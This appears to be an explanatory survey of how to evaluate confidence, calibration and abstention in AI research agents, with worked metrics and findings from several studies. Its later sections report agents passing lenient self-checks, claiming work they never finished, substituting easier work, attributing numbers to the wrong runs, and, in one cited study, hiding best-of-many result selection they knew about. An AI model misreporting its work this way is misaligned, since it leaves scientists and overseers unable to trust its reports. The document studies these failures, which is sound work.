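# Abstention and calibrated confidence in AI agents doing scientific work: how to evaluate them

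## Confidence, calibration and abstention: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool or runs code, reads the result and chooses its next step, until it returns a final answer or report. Scientists now use such agents to analyse data, search the literature, run simulations and write up the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, counts a system as a research agent only if it, rather than a human, selects the next action in at least one stage of the research. This excludes a chatbot that a scientist steers prompt by prompt.

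When an agent makes mistakes, the harm depends a good deal on whether the reader can tell which results are unreliable. An agent can signal doubt by attaching a confidence to a result. Ideally, this confidence is calibrated, meaning that results given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The agent can also abstain, which means saying that it cannot or should not answer on the evidence it has.

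### One task and how it can end

One task in BioMysteryBench, a set of biology data puzzles from the AI company Anthropic, runs roughly as follows. The agent receives sequencing files from twelve RNA samples. Experimenters knocked down one gene (cut its activity) in four samples and a different gene in another four, and the remaining four are controls. The agent must name both knocked-down genes. RNA sequencing measures how many copies of each gene's message the cells contain, so the natural plan is to count reads for each gene and look for one whose count drops in only one group of four. But knocking down one gene can also lower the counts of many others, and noise makes a few more appear to drop, so this search tends to produce several plausible candidates.

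Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard page from a company that tests models, describes four runs at this task. Claude Opus 5 chose its genes, checked them against the raw reads, and got both right. Muse Spark settled on a weak hit and returned the wrong genes. Kimi K3 ran out of time at the counting stage, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of time after starting its scan late. An agent could also name both genes but say that one is little better than a guess, or name one and leave the other open. It could report that the samples hold too few reads to decide, or decline the task because a safety filter has flagged the biology as dangerous.

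An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run, including every step, tool call and observation. The scientist who asked the question usually reads only the final report. Suppose an agent picks the wrong gene on a weak signal, and the report names the gene without mentioning that the signal was weak. This is a confident error, a wrong result presented as settled. The reasons for doubt appear only in the trajectory. When Vals AI had another model read the final messages of failed runs on the benchmark, confidently wrong answers far outnumbered expressions of uncertainty.

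Safety refusals and timeouts can resemble abstentions but should be distinguished from them. A safety refusal doesn't show whether the agent could have found the gene. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) therefore separates refusals from abstentions, since including refusals in a capability score would make the score harder to interpret. A timeout counts as an abstention only if the agent reports that it did not finish. Abstaining can also be a mistake. If the reads do single out both genes but the agent reports that the data are insufficient, it has over-abstained, and the scientist loses a result that the data supported.

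### What more evidence would settle

"The data are insufficient" can describe several different situations. The agent may have used a poor counting tool, and a better one would find the signal in the same files. The lab may have sequenced too shallowly, and a deeper run would answer the question. The target gene may be silent in this type of cell, so RNA sequencing can't show a drop, but the lab notebook would quickly identify the target. Or the question may no longer be answerable, for example if the expression of two genes fell together in every treated sample, the experimenters didn't record which one they had targeted, and the material is gone. To abstain usefully, the agent has to tell the scientist which of these situations applies, because only some of them are worth more work.

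Better models will reduce the number of questions that an agent cannot answer, but some will remain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in general in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their example is that web search cannot find a person's birthday if nobody ever published it.

Evaluators have trouble telling the cases apart too. In Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), up to five experts attempted each question, and some questions went unsolved. Such a question might be broken, the signal might be missing from the data, or the experts might have lacked the knowledge to answer it. Anthropic had required every question's author to supply a worked notebook showing that the signal exists, and after further checks it removed four questions as broken.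 It still concedes that "impossible" and "extraordinarily difficult" look the same for a task nobody has solved.

So "the data are inconclusive" is also a claim. It can be right or wrong, and an agent can make it with high or low confidence. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) treat it this way in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. Their system for checking scientific claims can return the verdict "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information", and it can abstain from any of the three when its confidence is low.

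### Measuring confidence

The simplest way to interpret a probability for a single run is as the fraction of times the agent would get the answer right if it attempted the same task many times. Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.6 five times on every BioMysteryBench question. Among the questions that human experts could also solve, the model was right at least four times out of five on 86% of those it ever got right. Among the questions the experts could not solve, that fell to 44%, and the model was right only once or twice on another 44%. For a question it gets right that rarely, a confidence of 90% stated before a run would be far too high, even if that run produced the right answer.

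Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguish two quantities. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. P(True) is the probability that a specific answer is correct. The two can differ a lot after a long analysis, because an agent that has checked its candidate gene against the raw reads has evidence it lacked when it read the question.

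Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formal definition. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level p, the answers it gives with confidence p are right with probability p. No finite test can check this at every possible level, so evaluators sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, in each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. Averaging the gaps, with larger bins counting for more, gives the expected calibration error:

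$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, B_m is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. A perfect score is zero.

The Brier score skips the bins. It takes each stated confidence p, compares it with the outcome y (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and averages the squared differences:

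$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and an agent that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. If an answer is right with probability q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

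Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. Neither number isolates it, so evaluators use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the confidences separate right from wrong no better than chance.

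### Ten answers, worked through

The table lists ten invented answers from one agent, in order of stated confidence. The last two columns show the agent's coverage and selective risk if it gives the answers down to that row and withholds the rest. Coverage is the share of tasks it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference | Coverage | Selective risk |
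|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 | 10% | 0% |
| B | 0.90 | wrong | 0.8100 | 20% | 50% |
| C | 0.85 | right | 0.0225 | 30% | 33% |
| D | 0.80 | right | 0.0400 | 40% | 25% |
| E | 0.75 | right | 0.0625 | 50% | 20% |
| F | 0.70 | wrong | 0.4900 | 60% | 33% |
| G | 0.65 | right | 0.1225 | 70% | 29% |
| H | 0.60 | wrong | 0.3600 | 80% | 38% |
| I | 0.55 | wrong | 0.3025 | 90% | 44% |
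| J | 0.50 | wrong | 0.2500 | 100% | 50% |

To compute the calibration error, we split the list into two bins of five. In the top half, the average confidence is 0.85 and four of the five answers are right, a gap of 0.05. In the bottom half, the average confidence is 0.60 and one of the five is right, a gap of 0.40. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.225. The agent is overconfident, mostly in its less confident answers.

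That figure depends on the bins, though. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin, as here, while Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. With ten bins of equal width, the same ten answers give a calibration error of 0.325. The difference matters less with thousands of answers, but tests of scientific agents are often small. A hundred tasks spread evenly over ten bins leave ten in each, and if the true hit rate in a bin is 80%, the observed rate will typically differ from it by a dozen percentage points by chance alone.

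The squared differences add up to 2.46, so the Brier score is 0.246, barely better than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. The confidences are poorly calibrated, but they still contain much of the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of the 25 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.80. If we used hindsight to relabel the five highest confidences as 0.8 and the five lowest as 0.2, the Brier score would drop to 0.16.

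The last two columns, read from the bottom up, show how the error rate changes as the agent withholds more answers. Answering everything gives an error rate of 50%. Withholding the five least confident answers lowers it to 20%, but leaves half the tasks unanswered, including one (G) that the agent had right. Plotting these pairs gives the risk–coverage curve. A larger sample would make the curve smoother, but the error rate would not necessarily keep falling as the agent withheld more. Here it rises past the halfway point, because the agent withholds correct answers while keeping B, which is wrong at 0.90 confidence. B is removed only when the agent withholds nine of its ten answers. A rule of the form "abstain when unsure" removes only the errors that the agent is unsure about, so confident errors remain.

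### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Suppose two agents each get five out of ten answers right. The first gives 0.99 confidence to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one. It is very poorly calibrated, because the answers it gives at 0.95 are never right, and its Brier score is 0.45. But its discrimination is perfect, and a user who knows to discard every answer below 0.97 keeps only the five right ones. The second agent gives 0.5 to all ten answers. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is better, at 0.25, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so a user can't tell which five to discard.

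Whether a scientist should prefer calibration or discrimination depends on how they use the confidence score. Someone who takes a single result's score of 0.95 at face value needs calibration, while someone who can set a cut-off using past results needs discrimination and can often correct the calibration afterwards. Guo and colleagues tested several such corrections, each fitted to answers with known outcomes, and found that adjusting a single parameter was often the most effective. Rescaling can't improve discrimination for an agent that gives every answer a score of 0.5, because the rescaled scores would still all be the same.

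Real systems can also have one of these properties without the other. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions to predict whether it would know an answer. On arithmetic, coding and story completion, its predictions still separated what it could do from what it could not, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Correcting an agent's probabilities afterwards may therefore not work well for research questions, which are often new, because the correction assumes that new tasks resemble the ones used to fit it. A more capable system is not necessarily better calibrated, either. On a standard image-recognition test, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older five-layer one but much more overconfident.

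### Where the ideas come from

Research on withholding answers long predates language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out a rule for pattern-recognition machines to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. For any given error rate, this rule rejects as few inputs as possible, provided that the probabilities are the true ones. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, built a general theory around coverage and risk. They also showed that, even with simple linear classifiers, a learner that must never err sometimes has to reject every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to deep networks and let the user choose the acceptable risk. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large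 language models can judge their own answers fairly well in the right format. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that models continue to guess partly because most tests reward a guess over "I don't know". Abdaljalil and colleagues have since measured risk and coverage for six language models on scientific claims. Accuracy differed only modestly between the models, while withholding low-confidence answers cut the error rate substantially. Almost all of this work scores a single answer to a single question, but an agent may take a hundred steps before it answers and can make a mistake at any of them.

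## How a wrong result forms during a run and reaches the report unmarked

To answer a research question, an agent reads the task and the data, chooses a method, runs code, interprets the output, checks its work and writes a report. Because each step builds on earlier ones, an early mistake carries through to the report unless the agent catches it at a later step. Three studies cover different parts of a run. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) gave an astrophysics agent tasks with known answers and examined its analyses. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) labelled the individual steps of agents' runs. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents write whole papers and compared the papers with the code and logs behind them.

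### A question the data cannot answer

Sometimes the mistake is already in the request. In one of Rawat and Flek's tasks, an open-source agent called CMBAgent receives the distances and redshifts of a set of exploding stars, Type Ia supernovae. The prompt asks it to fit two numbers: H₀, the present expansion rate of the universe, and Ω_Λ, the share of the universe's energy that is dark energy. Supernovae alone can determine only the second. The brightness m that we observe depends on the true brightness M_B of such a supernova, on H₀, and on a term f that contains the redshift z and Ω_Λ:

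$$m = M_B - 5\log_{10} H_0 + f(z, \Omega_\Lambda)$$

Raising H₀ by 10% changes the second term by about 0.2, and a matching change in M_B cancels it exactly. The data look the same either way, so they can't determine H₀ until another measurement fixes M_B.

Four of the five runs finished, and all four recovered Ω_Λ well, averaging 0.722 against a published 0.720. They also reported a value for H₀ as a measurement. According to Rawat and Flek, that value only reflected the prior, the range of values the fit allowed before using any data, here uniform from 50 to 90. If the data added no information about H₀, the fit would return the prior's mean and standard deviation, about 70 ± 12. The accepted value is also around 70, so a reader could easily mistake this result for a cautious measurement.

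Rawat and Flek describe H₀ as a parameter that the agent added against its instructions, but the prompt in their appendix asks for it. The agent should still have abstained on one of the two requested numbers, because the data supported an answer only for the other.

### Code that runs but computes the wrong thing

The choice of method can also decide the result without any sign of this in the report. In another task, CMBAgent had to fit the relation between the masses and radii of exoplanets, including the mass at which the relation changes slope. Published work puts this break at 127 ± 17 Earth masses. One run put it at about 118 and another at about 203. A third set up the model differently and reported the break on a scale that was not comparable with the others. In the run that found 118, the estimate of the scatter between planets sat at the edge of its allowed range, a sign that the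 range was too narrow. None of this appeared in the runs' reports, so a scientist who ran the agent once would not have learned that the answer depended on how the agent set up the fit.

Rawat and Flek measured coding errors more systematically with CAMB, a standard program that predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. They adapted 14 tasks from CMBAgent's own benchmark, each of which required calling CAMB with given parameters and saving the resulting curve. Three set-ups attempted each task ten times, for a total of 420 trials. The set-ups were GPT-4o-mini alone, with one attempt at writing the code per trial, and CMBAgent with and without access to CAMB's documentation. Each trial's score was the accuracy of the parameters multiplied by the accuracy of the curve, or zero if there was no usable output file.

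The bare model failed to produce usable output in about 91% of trials, and its average score was close to zero. CMBAgent without documentation produced usable output in 62% of trials but scored only 0.15. In about 47% of its trials, or about three quarters of those that delivered a curve, the parameters were at least roughly right but the curve was wrong. With the documentation, its score rose to 0.85.

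The bare model was the least capable of the three, but its failures were the easiest to notice because a crash produces no result that a user could mistake for a correct one. With the agent loop, many of the runs that had crashed produced curves instead, and most of those curves were wrong. Making an agent better at finishing tasks can therefore increase the number of confident errors if its ability to finish them correctly doesn't improve as much.

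The documentation did not remove the problem on every task. On one task, most runs left out a setting that controls how CAMB scales its output. CAMB normally multiplies each value by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π, where ℓ is larger for finer patterns on the sky. At ℓ = 1000 this factor is about 160,000, and the curves were off by a factor of roughly 100,000. On another task, the agent correctly computed a quantity for every ℓ but then averaged the values into one number, although the task asked for the curve. The code ran in both cases. The documentation did not prescribe the units or final processing for these quantities, so the agent had to know the convention or notice that the output looked wrong.

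GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current agents probably make far fewer of these mistakes. The results are more useful for showing how such errors reach a report unmarked than for estimating how often they occur today.

### Implausible outputs and ignored evidence

Researchers often catch a coding or modelling error because the result looks absurd. CMBAgent had a chance to do this when it was asked to infer the mass of the dark matter halo of the galaxy NGC 3198, and how strongly that mass concentrates towards the centre, from how fast the galaxy rotates. A heavy, diffuse halo and a lighter, more concentrated one can produce similar speeds, so the data are consistent with a wide range of combinations. The masses from the five runs differed by a factor of about 800. Three of the runs also produced concentrations that Rawat and Flek considered unphysical, including one at the upper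 limit of the allowed range. The output of one run included a remark that the plot of the two parameters was elongated, a sign of this trade-off, but none of the runs' estimates came with a caveat.

Ríos-García and colleagues studied how often agents fail to use what they have found. Their test system, Corral, has tasks in eight domains, including molecular simulation, operating an atomic force microscope, and identifying the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for changes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B together completed more than 25,000 runs. For a sample of runs, the researchers labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and linked the steps that depended on one another. They could then search for patterns, such as a hypothesis with no test linked to it.

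The sample had 619 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* In 68% of them, the agent ignored evidence at least once, obtaining a result and carrying on without using it. In 53%, it made a claim that it never tested. In 26%, it revised a belief in response to contrary evidence, and in only 7% did it use several independent tests to check one hypothesis.

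Ignoring evidence does not always lead to a wrong answer. The agents did so most often in routine workflows (82% of runs), where they performed best, and less often in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%), where they performed worst. Many intermediate results in a routine workflow may not matter. The 26% is a share of all labelled runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also labelled the runs, although its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time in a check on 25 runs.

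In another experiment, the researchers started new runs with steps copied from an earlier, successful run of the same task. In routine workflows such as building a machine-learning model, one or two of these steps raised the success rate. In identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning chemical syntheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. This suggests that agents can go wrong at almost any point where they have to interpret a result, so a correct set-up offers little protection.

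Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice of scaffold (the software loop around the model) accounted for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds cannot repair the problem. Their evidence for this is weaker because they compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops in which the model reasons and calls tools, without a separate checker.

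### Checks that share the error

An agent usually checks its own work before writing it up. The most detailed evidence on these checks comes from *Into the Unknown*, which also tests much newer models. Lee and colleagues recruited ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, and collected 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each problem starts from an existing paper. One of the paper's authors proposed a follow-up that, as far as they knew, nobody had published, and set out the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet.

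Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The agents had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and substantial computing power, with no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds. The instructions stated every condition the researchers would grade, including the rule that numbers in the submitted paper must trace back to the logs.

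The team audited 64 trajectories to see what went wrong and found lenient self-verification in 58. In those runs, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

In one example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions, called kernels, at two values of a setting, n_k = 6 and n_k = 7. Its script for launching the experiments included these families only at n_k = 7. The agent then wrote a second script to check whether all the experiments had finished, but this script took its list of expected experiments from the launch script. So the check returned "41/41", with no outputs missing, although the four experiments at n_k = 6 had never started. The agent continued to rely on this check in later reviews.

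The checking script worked correctly, but it could not have caught this mistake because any experiment missing from the launcher was also missing from the list of expected experiments. The check would have passed however many experiments the agent had forgotten. A script that read the original plan would have found the gap. The message "41/41" is also more reassuring than no check at all, both to the agent in later reviews and to anyone who reads the logs.

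Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake on a quantum computing problem. The task required results for four benchmark systems on two hardware layouts. The agent checked for results on only one layout, then recorded a pass for both.

Other checks focused on the form of the paper. On a chemistry problem, Claude Opus 4.8 searched its draft for compilation errors, leftover placeholders and undefined references, then reported that it had verified the whole paper. More than 500 steps later, it noticed that a table it had earlier called complete listed only 17 of the model's 27 features. By its own account, it read the finished text from start to end and found nine substantive errors that its automatic searches had missed.

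Lee and colleagues also recorded 34 trajectories in which the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but went on without fixing it, and 21 in which it replaced required work with something smaller or easier. This behaviour doesn't always mislead the reader. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, found that its method fell short of the target on a materials problem, tried at length to improve it, and then wrote a paper that reported the shortfall.

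An AI system, Claude Opus 5, drafted the audit, and three of the researchers then reviewed each of its 192 judgements. They agreed at once on 156 and settled the other 36 by discussion. The preprint is inconsistent about which runs the audit covers. In the text, the sample comes from all nine agents and is drawn from 105 submissions, but that total is left over from a version with seven agents. The list of audited runs also includes only seven agents. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three best performers, are missing. All six trajectories without lenient checking came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 12 in the sample. The other six agents checked too leniently in all 52 of theirs. The finding of lenient checking in 58 of 64 trajectories therefore applies mostly to the weaker agents in the benchmark.

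### Writing it up

None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which tests whether a reader can trust the paper's account of the work. A submission could fail for more than one reason. In 90, the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed.

Lee and colleagues passed a submission only if it satisfied every item on the integrity list. Six of the nine agents had no passing submissions and still would have had none if the standard had been 90% of the items, so small slips do not explain their failures. Under this looser standard, the other three agents would have had more passing submissions: 9 instead of 4 for Claude Opus 5.5, 9 instead of 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 13 instead of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

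The failures also differ in how much they would mislead a reader. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses the released judgements and gives typical cases. One paper states that the agent trained a model for 400 rounds when the logs show 320, and another reports ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent ran nine. Such a discrepancy may not change the conclusion, but it does mean that the paper is not a reliable description of the work. Lee and colleagues flagged misleading comparisons or conclusions in a much smaller group of 21 submissions.

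Alfaqeeh and colleagues then asked where the unsupported numbers came from. They searched the agents' files for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 submissions. They excluded values that were settings rather than results, which left 211, and the files supported 158 of these. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the files as the result of a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source there. The sample contained a larger share of easily matched numbers than the papers as a whole. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values attributed to the wrong experiment, metric or run.

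In one paper, the agent reported an error of 0.045 for its method, but 0.0453 was the standard deviation from a different experiment. In another, the agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that value came from a run of the baseline. A similar error in a literature review is citing a real source that does not support the sentence it follows.

The 47 to 6 split is weaker evidence against invention than it seems, because the files contain so many numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed the reported values to create decoys that were certain to be wrong, and 88% of the decoys still matched something in the files, so an invented number would usually have matched something too. One of the 47, a ratio of 1.57, appears in the files only as a running time of 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. The evidence for misattribution is stronger where the match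 is close in meaning, as with a standard deviation in place of an error or a baseline in place of the new method.

The decoys also show that checking whether a number appears somewhere in an agent's output is a poor test of whether the number is right. In the labelled samples, this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the files. It approves a number only if the overlap is large enough and greater than for any decoy. Human annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. But the checker approves only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest are also supported, so a lack of approval is weak evidence that a number is wrong.

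### How far to trust the integrity verdicts

GPT-6 Astra judged all the submissions and was also the top-scoring agent, so it may have favoured its own work. Lee and colleagues compared its grading with the views of the original scientists, and the two matched on all 41 judgements about whether a submission had achieved its scientific goal. But they did not ask the scientists whether a paper's numbers agreed with its logs.

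Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the count of 114 failures depends a good deal on the judge. The ranking was more stable, as both judges found the fewest problems in submissions by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's, and the most in those by open-weight agents. Since a competitor's model also ranked OpenAI's agents first, self-preference is unlikely to explain their whole lead. The second judge was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but with so few submissions the difference could be due to chance.

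GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions. The judge found no disagreement between paper and code in any of the 15, and no reported number that contradicted the records. Results from the checker, which doesn't use a language model, support the judge's findings. It could trace an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents, although it covered only four of GPT-6 Astra's submissions. Long autonomous runs therefore don't inevitably produce unmarked errors. An agent can also report its work faithfully and still do inadequate science. Only one of GPT-6 Astra's submissions was complete, and none met the standard the scientists had set.

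The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker could trace only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looks at a few headline figures in each paper, which Claude Opus 5.5 tends to get right, and seldom examines the rest. They haven't labelled enough of the agent's numbers to test this hypothesis.

### Error and deception

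Lee and colleagues call the 114 failing submissions "not honest". Their check compares a paper with the files behind it, so it can show that a statement is false but not why the agent made it. A confident error is deliberate deception only if the agent recognised that the statement was false or would mislead, and made it for that reason. The final report looks the same in both cases, so any evidence of whether the agent was mistaken or deceptive has to come from the trajectory.

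Most of the evidence points to error rather than deception. Nothing in the account of the "41/41" check suggests that Claude Fable 5 had noticed the missing experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its log that it had replaced some of the required runs with a mathematical argument, then recorded a pass for both hardware layouts. An agent trying to hide the substitution would be unlikely to have documented it. There were almost no failures on the integrity list's items that target overt cheating. For example, results typed into the code by hand accounted for failures on about 1% of the relevant items. Human authors make reporting errors too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automatic check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers.

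Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. This is closer to deception than copying a number from the wrong row. But contrary evidence in a trajectory doesn't prove that the agent recognised it, since agents in the Corral study often obtained a result and then proceeded as if they had never seen it.

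If an agent mixes up its results, it would help to have software that inserts each number into the paper directly from the results file, and completion checks that start from the original plan. But an agent that deceives deliberately could work around both, so its users would need someone else to inspect the run, which they often can't arrange at present. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

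## Whether agents know they may be wrong, and whether they act on it

Fewer runs would need outside inspection if agents flagged their own doubtful results. To do this, an agent must be less confident when its result is wrong, and that low confidence must change what it reports, for example by making it abstain. If the agent has low confidence but answers anyway, someone else can still withhold the answer.

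### Estimating success before, during and after a run

The most direct evidence on whether confidence drops comes from software. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent must change an existing program so that it passes a set of tests. The average task involves about 107 lines of code in four files. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success.

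The second agent made its first estimate before the attempt, when it could read the task and the program but could not run or change anything. During the attempt, it judged the trajectory so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it received the task and the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code). In a variant of this last step, it was prompted to look for bugs first. The table gives the average estimates.

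| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch | Finished patch, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

For finished patches, the average estimates of success were two to three and a half times the actual success rates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, while 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Always answering "50%" gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), and no model's estimates from before or after the run did as well. The best score was 0.26, from Claude Opus 4.5 after a bug hunt.

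Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch reassures the reviewing agent because it looks plausible. Before one attempt to add a dark-mode option to a web browser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that the solver would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. When it saw the finished patch, it called the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

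The averages support this explanation only in part. Seeing the patch raised GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate slightly but lowered those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3 Pro's could hardly have risen from 99%. Discrimination got worse for all three models. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, but with 100 tasks, each of these differences could be due to chance.

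Claude Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 17% during the run, when the reviewer could see three quarters of the trajectory, and 61% when it saw only the finished patch. The prompts may explain part of this gap, since the one used during the run asked about signs of confusion. Still, a scientist who reads only the final report is much like the reviewer who saw only the patch, because both see a tidy result without the difficulties the agent had in producing it.

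Falling confidence during a run was also a poor warning of failure. For GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and at the 75% mark their AUROC was barely above chance (0.5). Gemini 3 Pro did better, at 0.64.

Another possible cause is that models favour their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave an answer more confidence when it was presented as their own than when it came from a user. But this cannot explain the whole pattern in the coding tasks. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini 3 Pro's, and Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher, by 19 points. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

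### What a bug hunt changes

Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their average estimates by 12 to 15 points. In one task, a library catalogue was failing to return a certain identifier, and the patch added that identifier to the list of fields the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch 85%. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced the data further, correctly concluded that a later function would still drop the field, and gave the patch 25%.

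But when most attempts fail, simply lowering the estimates improves calibration, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the bug hunt found anything. A useful hunt should lower the estimates more for bad patches than for good ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered them by nearly the same amount, 12 and 11 points. Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration without the hunt by adjusting the ordinary estimates with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates. The calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt.

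That figure overstates how useful the estimates are, because rescaling leaves the AUROC at 0.58. The rescaled estimates are accurate on average, but they give an engineer little help in deciding which patches to check.

For the other two models, the bug hunt may have added real information, because it lowered their estimates more on failures than on successes. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 18 and 5, but neither difference was statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost about twice as much per task.

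### Newer models and scientific tasks

These experiments cover only coding and used models that are now several generations old. Later studies still find overconfidence, but the amount varies widely between models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing tasks in a computer terminal before starting them. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 to 41. All the models gave lower estimates on the harder of the two benchmarks, but their success rates fell by more.

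*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six AI labs. The agents stated a confidence for 167 of their wrong answers, and it was above 80% for 120 of these and below 50% for only 15. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary condition and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried, so a capable agent can avoid being badly overconfident.

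Seeing the outcome doesn't always make self-assessment worse, either. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents that act in an environment and have to satisfy several requirements at once. All eight judged their success more accurately after the run than before it, though they still tended to overestimate it. Such an agent can often observe whether an action had its intended effect. It is harder to tell from a plausible patch whether it will pass the tests, and many research results are similarly hard to check by inspection.

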